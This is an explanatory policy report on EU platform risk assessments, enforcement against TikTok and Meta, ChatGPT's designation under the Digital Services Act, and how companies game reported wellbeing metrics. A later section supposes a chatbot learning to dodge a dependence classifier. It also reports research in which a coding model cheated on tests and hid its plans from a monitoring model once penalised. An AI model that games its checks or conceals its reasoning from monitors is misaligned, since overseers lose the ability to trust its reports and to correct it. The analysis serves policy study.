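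Each designated service must assess its systemic risks at least once a year. Article 34 of the Act lists the risks to cover, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and requires companies to consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes to them. Companies must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

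An independent auditor checks each year whether the company has met its duties. The company doesn't have to publish its assessment until after the audit, and it can remove confidential information first. The first assessments were due in August 2023, but the public couldn't read them until November 2024. The Commission receives the full assessment without waiting for publication, and it can demand internal data and documents. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request unpublished data to study systemic risks.

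Under the Act, companies give the regulator a confidential report and publish a redacted one. But the Act doesn't specify any wellbeing metrics. A company has to consider whether its service harms users' health, for example by keeping them awake, but it doesn't have to report how many users lose sleep or what share would be too many.

### What companies wrote

In *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation in The Hague, reviews the reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for 2023 to 2025. Each report was over 100 pages long. The later ones were better organised and easier to read, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in their content. Companies listed their criteria for judging how severe a risk was, but did not explain what level they would accept or which measurements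 they based their ratings on. X, for example, sorts risks into three tiers but gives no thresholds for them.

The companies provided some numbers but often left out other numbers that readers would need to interpret them. The last column of this table shows how a chatbot company could do the same.

| What the company reported | What readers still can't tell | Chatbot equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
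| TikTok: total videos and other content it removed proactively | How much illegal content it missed | Number of crisis referrals, without missed cases |
| X: how many appeals against one warning label succeeded | Whether the labels that nobody appealed were correct | Number of complaints about mistaken crisis referrals |
| Instagram: automated removals that it later reversed | How much harmful content it left up | Rate of false alarms, without missed cases |
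| Facebook: ways in which its upload filters can cause harm | Whether they did, and how often | A statement that some users may become attached |

TikTok calls its proactive removals a sign that its moderation works. But if it removed 900,000 illegal videos before anyone reported them, that could be 90% of one million illegal videos or 9% of ten million.

X's figure is even less informative. Users appealed about 2% of the labels, and X overturned 1% of the labels they appealed and concluded that its labels were roughly 99% accurate. Out of 100,000 labelled posts, that would be 2,000 appeals and 20 reversals, and the other 98,000 labels may not have been checked.

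ECNL also criticises TikTok for reporting over 98% accuracy in its automated moderation when it reinstated about 43% of the content users complained about. Both figures could be right, because people are more likely to appeal when a company has made a mistake. If TikTok had removed 100 million items with 98% accuracy, it would have made two million mistakes, more than the 1.3 million items it reinstated. ECNL found no serious discussion of the mismatch in TikTok's risk assessment, so readers have to work out the explanation themselves.

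ECNL's review focused on fundamental rights, such as privacy and free expression, so it is only indirect evidence about wellbeing. It cites other analyses that found gaps in the reports' methods and evidence, including one by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines what TikTok wrote about wellbeing in its 2025 report. TikTok acknowledges that watching similar videos repeatedly may harm users even if every video follows its rules, and that its recommendations may contribute to extended use. It rates these risks together with dangerous challenges and contact between users, in a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks". TikTok rates the category's severity as medium-high, its probability as likely, and the risk that remains after safeguards as medium.

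A single rating for so many problems can hide opposite trends. If dangerous challenges became half as common while twice as many teenagers stayed up scrolling, the rating might still be medium. The rating also can't show whether minors are at greater risk than adults, although TikTok describes the two groups separately.

The evidence for the medium rating also doesn't measure TikTok's main safeguard against repetitive videos. This safeguard, "dispersion", breaks up runs of similar videos that TikTok's rules allow, but TikTok cites removals of videos that break its rules. Isola points out that these removals can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video in a row on the same theme. TikTok also reports how many people adopted the tools it offers users, rather than whether the tools worked. A chatbot company could similarly report that 50 million people saw a reminder to take a break, without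 checking whether any of them took one.

The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, publishes reports with the Commission on the most prominent risks across the designated services. Without a common metric, the reports can't show whether teenagers fare worse on one service than on another.

ECNL wants the Commission to specify which data companies should include. That seems more promising than waiting for another round, since companies have already had three chances to improve without clear instructions.

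### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission has started to identify some of the missing data through enforcement. In 2026 it issued three preliminary findings about how the design of social media affects users' wellbeing:

| Date | Service | Main concern | Changes the Commission wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective screen-time breaks and adapt recommendations |
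| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | The same features | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add breaks and make recommendations less focused on engagement |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image | Base recommendations on what users say they want, rather than on signals such as viewing time |

In February, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that TikTok had disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, including how long minors used the app at night and how often users opened it. In July, it said in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) that Meta had also disregarded available information about minors' use at night.

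If the Commission is right, companies that could choose their own evidence left out some of the most relevant data they had, which is a strong argument for naming the metrics in advance. The Commission opened its Meta investigation in May 2024 and took almost 26 months to reach a preliminary view. A one-sentence rule requiring Meta to report minors' use between midnight and 5 a.m. could have made clear that the figure belonged in the assessment.

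Night-time use and frequent use, like other usage patterns, are imperfect indicators of dependence. The Commission hasn't said how much use is too much, and its announcement about Meta gives no figures. Parents therefore know that the data exist and that the Commission considers them important, but not how many children use Instagram at 2 a.m.

The November case goes beyond usage data. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators studied about 20,000 videos, with advice from mental health specialists and design experts. The investigators concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. Officials said they hadn't needed access to the exact algorithm. They kept their test methods secret so that platforms couldn't tailor their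 products to the tests.

Regulators could test chatbots in much the same way. They could create simulated users who become steadily more attached to a chatbot and check whether its safeguards still work after two weeks of conversation. This would be particularly useful if the company's own assessment reported only that the safeguards existed.

TikTok's admissions in its risk assessment may have made the Commission's case easier. According to Martin, the Commission said that TikTok had identified some of the problems itself but had failed to analyse them properly. This gives some support to CalChamber's warning that companies will be less candid if others can use their assessments against them. TikTok's lawyers might prefer next year's report to be vaguer about how recommendations prolong use. A company has less room to be vague when it has to report a figure.

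*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a TikTok spokesperson called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless". TikTok also rejected the November finding, saying that the platform gives users direct control over what they see. A post on Verfassungsblog (2026), a constitutional law site, argues that the legal grounds for the Meta finding are also open to challenge and that the decision is better understood as strategic and symbolic.

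The Commission doesn't appear to have made a final decision in any of these cases. If it confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion. Fines that large could exceed the profits from a large amount of late-night use.

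Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, argues that the Act's reliance on companies' own reports puts regulators at a disadvantage, because they have to prove that a company did too little when nobody has clearly defined what would be enough. Dittmer draws on research by Amnesty International, which found that TikTok could take a child's account from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some including suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. ECNL found that the platforms' assessments hadn't addressed Amnesty's research.

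### Whether products have changed

The clearest design change under the Act came from a simpler case. In April 2024 TikTok launched a rewards programme in France and Spain through TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its app. Users earned points for tasks such as watching videos and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for vouchers. TikTok hadn't submitted a risk assessment before the launch. The Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok paused it within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently.

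That success may be hard to repeat. The programme was new and available in only two EU countries, so TikTok gave up little by dropping it, whereas infinite scroll is central to the main app. A missing assessment is also much easier to prove than an inadequate one. The case suggests that a duty to assess features before launch can work when the company doesn't yet depend on them for revenue.

Companies have also added tools for limiting use, but the Commission considers many of them ineffective. It found that users can easily dismiss TikTok's and Meta's time limits, and that parental controls require time and skill from parents. A report that counts these tools as progress could make a service look safer even if people's use hasn't changed.

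TikTok has run at least one experiment on a safeguard. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after watching a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

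This case shows why a disclosure mandate shouldn't simply require more experiments on users. A company could compare two promising safeguards without leaving anyone unprotected. It could also introduce one safeguard gradually, under rules that end the experiment and give everyone the safeguard as soon as it appears to help.

### ChatGPT's first assessment

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had applied the Act's strictest rules to a generative AI service. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to queries, including by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold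 for designation.

It is less clear whether OpenAI has to assess conversations that don't involve a search. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT when the nearest pharmacy closes, then spends two hours talking about his divorce. ChatGPT might search the web to answer the first question but not for the rest of the conversation. If the Act covers only search, OpenAI's assessment could leave out most of the conversations that matter for emotional dependence.

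*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) discusses whether OpenAI's obligations under the DSA extend to ChatGPT's chat function. The Commission's decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Article 34 also requires companies to assess risks from a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is one. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking features and not for its messaging service, so it doesn't always treat everything in an app as one service.

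The wider reading fits the product better, because users get replies with and without web search in the same window and may not notice the difference. A model that flatters people while chatting could also flatter them when it summarises search results about their symptoms. But OpenAI could reasonably argue that the Commission designated a search engine, and it may take a dispute over the first assessment to settle the question.

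OpenAI's new duties begin in January 2027. The first services the Commission designated published their assessments about 15 months after their duties began. If OpenAI takes as long, its assessment will become public around April 2028. California's first yearly reports on crisis referrals are due earlier, in July 2027.

By April 2028 the assessment may describe models that OpenAI has already replaced. Slaughter and May point out that generative AI changes faster than most services the Act covers, and that there is little guidance on how to assess it. OpenAI must assess a new function in advance if it is likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks, but a change to the model's personality might not count as a new function. The ChatGPT update that reinforced some users' delusions in spring 2025 would have been a good test of this rule, because it looked routine but affected some people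 much more than many new buttons or menus do.

The Act doesn't require OpenAI to update its 2025 estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning or heightened attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI could publish new estimates for the EU, checked by clinicians and given with margins of error, or it could rate the risk to mental wellbeing as "medium" and describe its safeguards. Judging by the social media reports, the second seems more likely unless the Commission asks for figures.

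The assessment will also have to cover advertising, which OpenAI recently introduced in ChatGPT in 31 European countries. Advertising gives OpenAI a reason to keep people using ChatGPT longer, so in a useful assessment it would compare how long people use ChatGPT, and how they feel, before and after ads arrived in their country. If ads arrived everywhere at once, OpenAI could instead compare users who see ads with paying subscribers who don't, though the two groups would differ in other ways.

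Vetted researchers may learn more than the general public because they can ask OpenAI for data on systemic risks and on whether its safeguards work, subject to protections for confidentiality and trade secrets. They could request the rate of emotional reliance among EU users in the weeks before and after a model change, or help test which dependence indicators predict later harm. Other researchers have a right only to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which is much less useful because most conversations are private.

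ECNL warns that data access won't make up for poor public reports. Few civil society groups have the expertise to request and analyse unpublished data, and platforms often make access difficult or refuse it. A charity that helps lonely teenagers is unlikely to employ someone with that expertise, but it could use a published table.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The Commission proposed two further laws in autumn 2026, both of which use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that no EU legislative text had done this before. The KIDS Act, proposed in September, would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule, so the DSA's assessments may influence products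 through new legislation as well as fines.

The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, is a consumer protection law. It would require companies to give people effective controls to turn off features that can encourage excessive or compulsive use, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the law's ban on deceptive and manipulative design would apply to every business with an online interface. A companion app with two million users, far too small for designation under the DSA, would therefore have to comply. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for infringements that are widespread across the EU.

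An off switch is weaker than the remedy the Commission wants from Meta, which is to turn autoplay and infinite scroll off by default. A switch changes nothing for users who don't find it or don't use it, and the people who most need it may be the least likely to use it. The Commission identified this same problem with TikTok's and Meta's existing tools.

It is also unclear how the rule would work for a chatbot, which has no feed to scroll. The closest equivalents might be a companion character's unprompted messages, or its pleas when a user tries to leave. A company could quite easily add a switch for the unprompted messages. The pleading may come from the model's training, so the company might have to retrain the model or give it new instructions. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the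 proposal would protect consumers well when they deal with AI agents.

The ban on manipulative design might do more for chatbot users. It would come with a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. If tests showed that several companion chatbots used guilt to prolong conversations, the Commission might be able to blacklist that practice for all of them. Officials could then check for it with scripted conversations, without first agreeing on how many users were dependent.

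The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, haven't yet taken positions on the proposal, and its rules would apply only 12 months after it entered into force. Commentators have described it mainly as a set of rules on design, advertising and sales, rather than a duty to report how users are doing. Regulators could open a companion app to check for an off switch, but they would still need to collect wellbeing metrics to learn whether people who used the switch slept better or saw more of their friends.

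## How companies game or avoid a reported metric

If a law names the figures that companies must report, the companies can't leave out the least flattering ones, as they can in the EU's risk assessments. But they will also know which numbers to improve, and may find ways to do that without helping users.

The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy in 1975. When officials tried to control the economy using a reliable statistical pattern, the pattern would break down. People now usually state Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

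A target can work if the cheapest way to hit it is to do what its designers wanted. Suppose a companion chatbot company wants to cut its reported dependence rate by a third. Making the chatbot less clingy would cost $20 million a year in lost subscriptions, while narrowing the definition of dependence would take an analyst a week. Regulators can make such shortcuts harder, but most ways of doing so have drawbacks.

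### Turning away the hardest cases

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania introduced public report cards on coronary bypass surgery, which showed how often patients died. Surgeons could improve their results by operating better or by declining to operate on people who were likely to die. Adjusting the death rates for how ill patients were didn't fully solve this problem, because surgeons could see signs of risk that the data left out, such as how frail a patient looked getting out of a chair.

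*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) used national data on older heart patients and found that the report cards did lead hospitals and surgeons to select their patients. One benefit was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. On balance, though, treatment used more resources and patients did worse, especially the sicker ones. Dranove and colleagues limit this conclusion to the short run, so the report cards may have done more good later.

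Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a blog post on this research, concludes that surgeons' report cards seem to affect either quality or patient selection only when the public can see them. If chatbot companies behave the same way, keeping their reports confidential would reduce gaming but also lead to less improvement.

A chatbot company could lower its reported rate of dependence by closing the accounts of dependent users. If a chatbot has 100 million weekly users and the company flags 300,000 of them as dependent, the rate is 0.30%. Banning 100,000 of those users would reduce it to about 0.20%. Some of the banned users might turn to friends, but others might move to an app with no crisis referrals.

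The chatbot equivalent of a teaching hospital might be a human therapist. If the company instead helps 100,000 dependent users find a therapist, and they stop using the chatbot, its rate also falls to 0.20%. The rate doesn't show whether the company banned these people or helped them, but they would know. An independent firm could therefore survey a random sample of everyone who used the chatbot in the previous quarter, including those who left and those the company banned.

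Surveying former users would cost more than surveying current ones, and the most informative respondents might be the hardest to reach. For example, someone whose companion character disappeared overnight may delete any email that mentions the company. The company would also have to share contact details for users who may not have told their families about the chatbot.

A cheaper remedy is to have companies report, alongside the dependence rate, how many accounts they closed and how many conversations they ended after their classifier flagged a user. A sudden rise in either number would prompt questions. But companies also close accounts for good reasons, such as threats of violence or children lying about their age, so a company could look bad for enforcing its rules properly.

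### Overstating the inputs

Americans choosing a nursing home can look up its federal star rating, which used to rely on staffing levels that the home reported itself. The government began collecting payroll records in 2016 and has used them in the ratings since April 2018, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019).

Researchers from Harvard and Vanderbilt examined 15,399 nursing homes and found that 70% had reported more direct-care staff than their payroll records showed, according to McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*. The gap was widest at for-profit homes. A separate Kaiser Health News analysis, also covered by McKnight's, found that average staffing was 12% lower in the payroll data than homes had reported. At that rate, a home that claimed four hours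 of care per resident per day would have provided about three and a half.

Barbara Bowers, a nursing researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, says in WPR's *Nursing home staffing varies greatly* that nursing homes sometimes misreport staffing deliberately, but often just don't keep track. The old reports also covered only the two weeks or so before an inspection, when a home had a strong incentive to fill its shifts.

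The star ratings may have made nursing homes' staffing figures less reliable. *The Relationship Between Reported Staffing and Expenditures in Nursing Homes* found that reported staffing of licensed practical nurses tracked homes' spending less closely after the ratings began. More nurses should cost more, so some of the reported improvement may not have been real.

Chatbot companies could also overstate their inputs, such as how many clinicians review flagged conversations. A company might report 200 trained reviewers when most of them spend their time deleting spam. Payroll records could expose this, and they are hard to fake because employers need them to pay people correctly. Companies also keep usage logs for billing and advertising, which an auditor could use to recalculate how many teenagers were on a chatbot at 2 a.m., but they don't need accurate records of users' loneliness to run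 their business.

In August 2026, Meta agreed to independent audits as part of a settlement with more than 50 attorneys general, worth up to $17.1 billion, over claims that Instagram and Facebook harm children. Meta denied the claims. The auditor will have access to the company's staff, systems, internal documents and raw data, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it. The audits will last five years, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*.

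The arrangement has several weaknesses. Meta helps choose the auditor and doesn't have to follow most of the auditor's recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents probably won't see the data. The auditor mainly checks whether Meta carries out the settlement's terms, and Meta could comply with every term without teenagers feeling any better. Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta who testified at the trial, wants the harm young people experience to be measured independently.

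Auditing a chatbot's crisis figures would be more intrusive, because someone would have to read private conversations, though only a small random sample of them. A company that counted honestly but used a bad definition would still pass the audit.

### Choosing what to count

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required social networks to publish a report twice a year on how they handled complaints about illegal content (Drabiniok, *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*, 2019). Facebook's first report, for the first half of 2018, listed 1,704 complaints, though it had more than 32 million active users in Germany. YouTube reported about 215,000 complaints and Twitter about 260,000 (Clifford Chance, *Facebook issued with 2 million euro fine*, 2019).

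According to Business Recorder, users could complain through Facebook's ordinary flagging tool or through a separate, harder-to-find procedure for the German law, and Facebook counted only complaints made through the separate procedure. Germany's Federal Office of Justice assumed that Facebook had also received many complaints through the flagging tool, and concluded that the report was incomplete, according to DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints*.

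The Office fined Facebook €2 million in July 2019, equal to about 20 minutes of its 2018 worldwide revenue. Facebook maintained that its reports complied with the law, which was a reasonable argument because someone who flags a post for breaking Facebook's rules isn't necessarily alleging that it is illegal.

A chatbot company that had to report complaints about psychological harm could similarly count only those sent through a form three menus deep, and not those from users who pressed the thumbs-down button and typed "this is making me worse". The German officials could compare Facebook with rivals that had reported over 100 times as many complaints. If every company had hidden its form, Facebook's total of 1,704 might have looked normal.

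Companies can also change who counts as a user. Suppose the company with 300,000 dependent users adds its model to a search box, and 50 million people use the box without ever chatting. If it includes them in the denominator, its dependence rate falls from 0.30% to 0.20%, and nobody is better off. Several other changes would produce the same rate:

| What the company does | Users it reports as dependent | Weekly users it counts | Reported rate | People who stop being dependent |
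| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 300,000 | 100 million | 0.30% | None |
| Counts people who only use the search box | 300,000 | 150 million | 0.20% | None |
| Requires flags in two conversations instead of one | 200,000 | 100 million | 0.20% | None |
| Bans 100,000 dependent users | 200,000 | 99.9 million | 0.20% | Unknown |
| Makes the chatbot less clingy | 200,000 | 100 million | 0.20% | 100,000 |

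Publishing the number of dependent users next to the rate would expose the search-box trick, because the number would still be 300,000. A regulator would have to set the definition of a dependent user, as well as the denominator, to stop companies from requiring two flags instead of one.

Fixed definitions go out of date. A rule written for typed chats might not fit a voice assistant in a car, or an agent that books travel and also talks with users about personal problems. Companies may also design around a threshold. If the denominator included only people who sent at least five messages a week, a company could enlarge it by having its search box end every answer with a friendly question, so that some people who came only to search would send enough messages to be counted. Regulators would need to update the definitions every few years and have companies report under both the old and new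 versions for a while, at extra cost.

Meta's research on Facebook shows how much the definition can matter when measuring dependence. In *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), Cheng, Burke and Davis surveyed about 20,000 US users in May 2018, when all three worked at Facebook. They counted use as problematic only if someone reported both a serious negative effect, such as very often losing sleep, and trouble with control or preoccupation. In the survey, 3.1% of users met this definition. The researchers called that figure an upper bound because some others in the field require more symptoms.

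Tech Oversight Project's *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm* (2025), a campaign group's summary of court documents, describes what appears to be the same survey. It reports that 58% of users had some level of social media addiction (55% mild and 3.1% severe). That total is almost 19 times the published estimate. Cheng and colleagues avoided the word "addiction" because researchers don't agree on how to diagnose it.

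A later internal study also asked whether people felt guilty about their use, and found a higher rate of problematic use. It may be the source of the figure of about one in eight in The Week's *Facebook negatively impacts sleep, work, relationships for about 1 in 8 users*. Writing on Meta's behalf in *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research*, Raychoudhury (2021) said that estimates vary widely "depending on how it's measured". A company free to choose its own definition could therefore defend 3%, 12% or 58%, and would probably publish 3%.

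Regulators would need to specify how companies choose whom to survey, as well as the definition. Cheng and colleagues recruited people through an advert on Facebook, and their respondents were older and more often female than active users in general. The people who reported problematic use tended to be younger and male, so the survey may have missed others like them. They were also 2.6 times as likely to deactivate their accounts, and people with deactivated accounts can't see adverts on Facebook. The 3.1% estimate could therefore be too low even under the study's own definition.

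### Neglecting what the target leaves out

In the early 2000s, the UK government set targets for public services in England, especially the National Health Service (NHS), and managers who missed them risked public criticism and losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror". It cut hospital waiting times, which Nicholas Timmins, who has written about the UK's health services, says in an LSE document fell "sharply and steadily".

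Ambulance services in all parts of the UK aimed to reach 75% of the most urgent emergency calls within eight minutes, but only England made the target part of a public star rating. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) found that only England met the target. This suggests that managers respond more strongly when failure damages their reputation, although higher stakes also give them more reason to game the target.

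Sometimes waiting times improved in ways that harmed other patients. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling or delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital's clinical director told a parliamentary committee that 25 patients had lost vision over two years because of the delays, and that the true number was probably higher.

Family doctors found another way to meet a target without serving its purpose. In 2005, they were supposed to offer every patient an appointment within two working days. Many stopped letting patients book further ahead, according to *Performance targets*, a web page on managing public services. A patient who wanted an appointment the following Thursday had to wait until Tuesday or Wednesday to book it.

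Bevan and Hood's article *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* lists four possible explanations when an organisation reports that it has met its targets, and argues that neither the government nor the public can tell which is true. The same explanations could apply to a chatbot company with a target for issuing crisis referrals quickly:

| Explanation | What it would mean for the chatbot |
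| --- | --- |
| The organisation did well at everything | Users in crisis get help quickly, and nothing else suffers |
| It did well only where someone was measuring | Referrals are quick, but the staff who worked on dependence have moved to the crisis team |
| It met the target in a way that defeats the purpose | The chatbot gives a helpline number at the first sad word and ends the conversation |
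| It missed the target and hid the failure | The company leaves out crises that it detected late |

Meta could meet one target in its settlement without answering the most serious reports. The company must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). If 900 of every 1,000 reports were about spam and 100 were about encouragement to self-harm, Meta could answer only the spam reports and still reach 90%. An automatic reply might also count as an answer, depending on the terms.

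A paired metric would make this harder. A regulator could also require Meta to state how long the slowest 10% of reports took, or how often it removed the content after a valid report. For a chatbot, the regulator could pair the speed of crisis referrals with the share of users who say the referral helped. But pairing works only against problems the regulator foresees, and the several-tasks model implies that companies will still shift effort away from whatever remains unmeasured. Each extra metric also adds costs and makes the report harder for a parent to follow.

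Bevan and Hood's article also distinguishes "dials", such as waiting times, which officials can read directly and use for targets, from "tin openers", such as death rates, which are too error-prone for that and should only prompt officials to investigate. The number of notifications sent to children after midnight could serve as a dial. The share of users who show signs of suicidal planning is closer to a tin opener. It could rise because a chatbot makes people worse or because a rival's troubled users have switched to it.

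Targets that become stricter each year also create what *Performance targets* calls the ratchet effect, in which managers hold back some improvement to be sure of meeting the next target. If a regulator expected a 10% cut in dependence every year, a company that could achieve a 40% cut now would have a reason to spread it over about five years. Publishing the figures without yearly targets would avoid this, but would put less pressure on companies to improve.

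### Training the chatbot to avoid the classifier

Chatbot companies have an option that hospitals didn't. They can train their product directly on the measuring instrument.

Suppose a classifier flags conversations in which users seem dependent, often because they type things like "you're the only one who understands me", and the company penalises the model during training for each flagged conversation. The model could learn to encourage users to see their friends, which is what the company wants. It could also learn to change the subject just before a user becomes sentimental, and to say "same time tomorrow?" instead of "I missed you". Both would reduce flags, but in the second case the user might still come back every night.

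Suppose that in the earlier example 375,000 users are dependent and the classifier detects 80% of them, which gives the 300,000 in the report. After training, the number of dependent users rises to 400,000, but the classifier misses half of them because their conversations no longer contain the wording it detects. The company would report that dependence had fallen from 0.30% to 0.20%, even though the number of dependent users had risen by 25,000.

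This is conjecture for dependence, since nobody appears to have documented it in a commercial chatbot, but there is good evidence that models can behave this way in other settings. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described a model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without writing working code. A second model read the first model's written reasoning and flagged plans to cheat. When the researchers penalised the flagged reasoning during training, the first model learned to stop writing down its plans but often cheated anyway.

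Companies may find it harder to hide emotional reliance, because the signs are mostly in what users type, which a model can influence only indirectly. Automated scores still warrant caution. OpenAI's October 2025 update looked much better in automated tests than in clinicians' ratings, partly because the two evaluations compared it with different models.

Even a company that never trains on the classifier can fool itself when it chooses between models. Suppose it tests 20 versions on 75,000 users each, and the true dependence rate is 0.30% for all of them. The measured rates would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 percentage points, and the lowest of the 20 would typically be about 0.26%. The company could launch that version and announce progress in good faith. Measuring it again with new users would correct the mistake.

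A regulator could ban companies from training on the classifier they use for reporting, but this could rule out the best tool for teaching a chatbot not to encourage dependence. It would be better to let companies train on one classifier and report results from another, which an outside body keeps secret. However, two classifiers built from similar examples may miss the same things, so a model that learns to avoid detection by one may partly avoid detection by the other.

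Independent surveys offer a better check because a model can't change the questions. If the classifier's rate fell by a third but just as many randomly chosen users said they had stopped seeing friends, the regulator would know to investigate. But surveys are too imprecise to confirm the rate itself, since a firm would need nearly 40,000 respondents each time to reliably detect a fall from 0.30% to 0.20%. It would have to ask about more common problems, such as lost sleep, and accept that the answers might not rise and fall with severe dependence.

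### Not finding out

A company can avoid reporting a bad result by not doing the research. Lawyers for US school districts accuse Meta of stopping a study for this reason. In 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on the study, Project Mercury, which tested what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

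The lawyers allege that Meta then called off further work and decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One employee insisted the study did show an effect on social comparison. Another worried that staying silent would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The lawyers also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

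Meta disputes this account. According to Legal Reader, its spokesman Andy Stone said the study was a pilot to see whether the researchers could overcome expectation effects, and that it ended because they couldn't. His objection makes scientific sense, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better after quitting and answer the survey accordingly. The 2026 trial in which people gave up AI assistants has the same weakness.

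The objection is less convincing as a reason to stop. Meta could have published the pilot with a warning about its flaws. It could also have tried a design that depends less on expectations, such as changing how many posts about other people's perfect holidays appear in some users' feeds without telling them. Meta can run that experiment, which outsiders can't easily do. Still, the account of why Meta stopped comes from its opponents' lawyers, who chose which documents to quote, and those documents weren't public when the lawyers filed the account.

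Meta published the work by Cheng and colleagues, but much of its research came out against its wishes. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* announces a catalogue of 31 internal studies that whistleblowers leaked or litigation made public. When Meta released some of its leaked slides, it said in a note in Facebook's *Instagram teen annotated research deck* that it hadn't designed the research to measure prevalence. That may well be true, but then even a leak can leave the public without a measure of prevalence, which is the figure it most needs.

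Other technology companies may conclude from Meta's experience that research on their users is dangerous. A New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harms to young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). The company is also appealing a Los Angeles jury's verdict that blamed it for a young user's social media addiction. A cautious lawyer at a chatbot company might advise against asking users whether they have stopped seeing friends. This is conjecture, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published research on their users since the lawsuits against Meta began.

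Meta's settlement bans it from making misleading statements about its safety features, but a company can comply with such a ban by saying nothing. A duty to measure would close that gap by requiring a company to collect specified wellbeing metrics even if it expected bad results. The duty would need a minimum sample size. A company that surveyed 200 users and found six who were dependent could report a rate of 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%. It could repeat the survey every year and almost never find a statistically significant change.

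Requiring companies to measure wellbeing could also narrow what they study. If the law required questions about loneliness and sleep, a company might stop paying for research on delusions, because the findings could only hurt the company. Outside researchers could study some of the neglected topics. Under the settlement, Meta will support an independent research foundation and share data from users who consent, according to IAPP.

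Asking for consent is fairer to users but can skew the results, as uneven response rates do in surveys, because struggling teenagers may be less likely to share their data. Researchers could partly correct for this with a few anonymous totals for all users, such as hours of use, but people who use an app the same amount may feel very differently about it.

Legislators could also give companies some legal protection for candid reports. US pilots, for example, can report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. This gives pilots a reason to describe near misses that nobody else would have known about.

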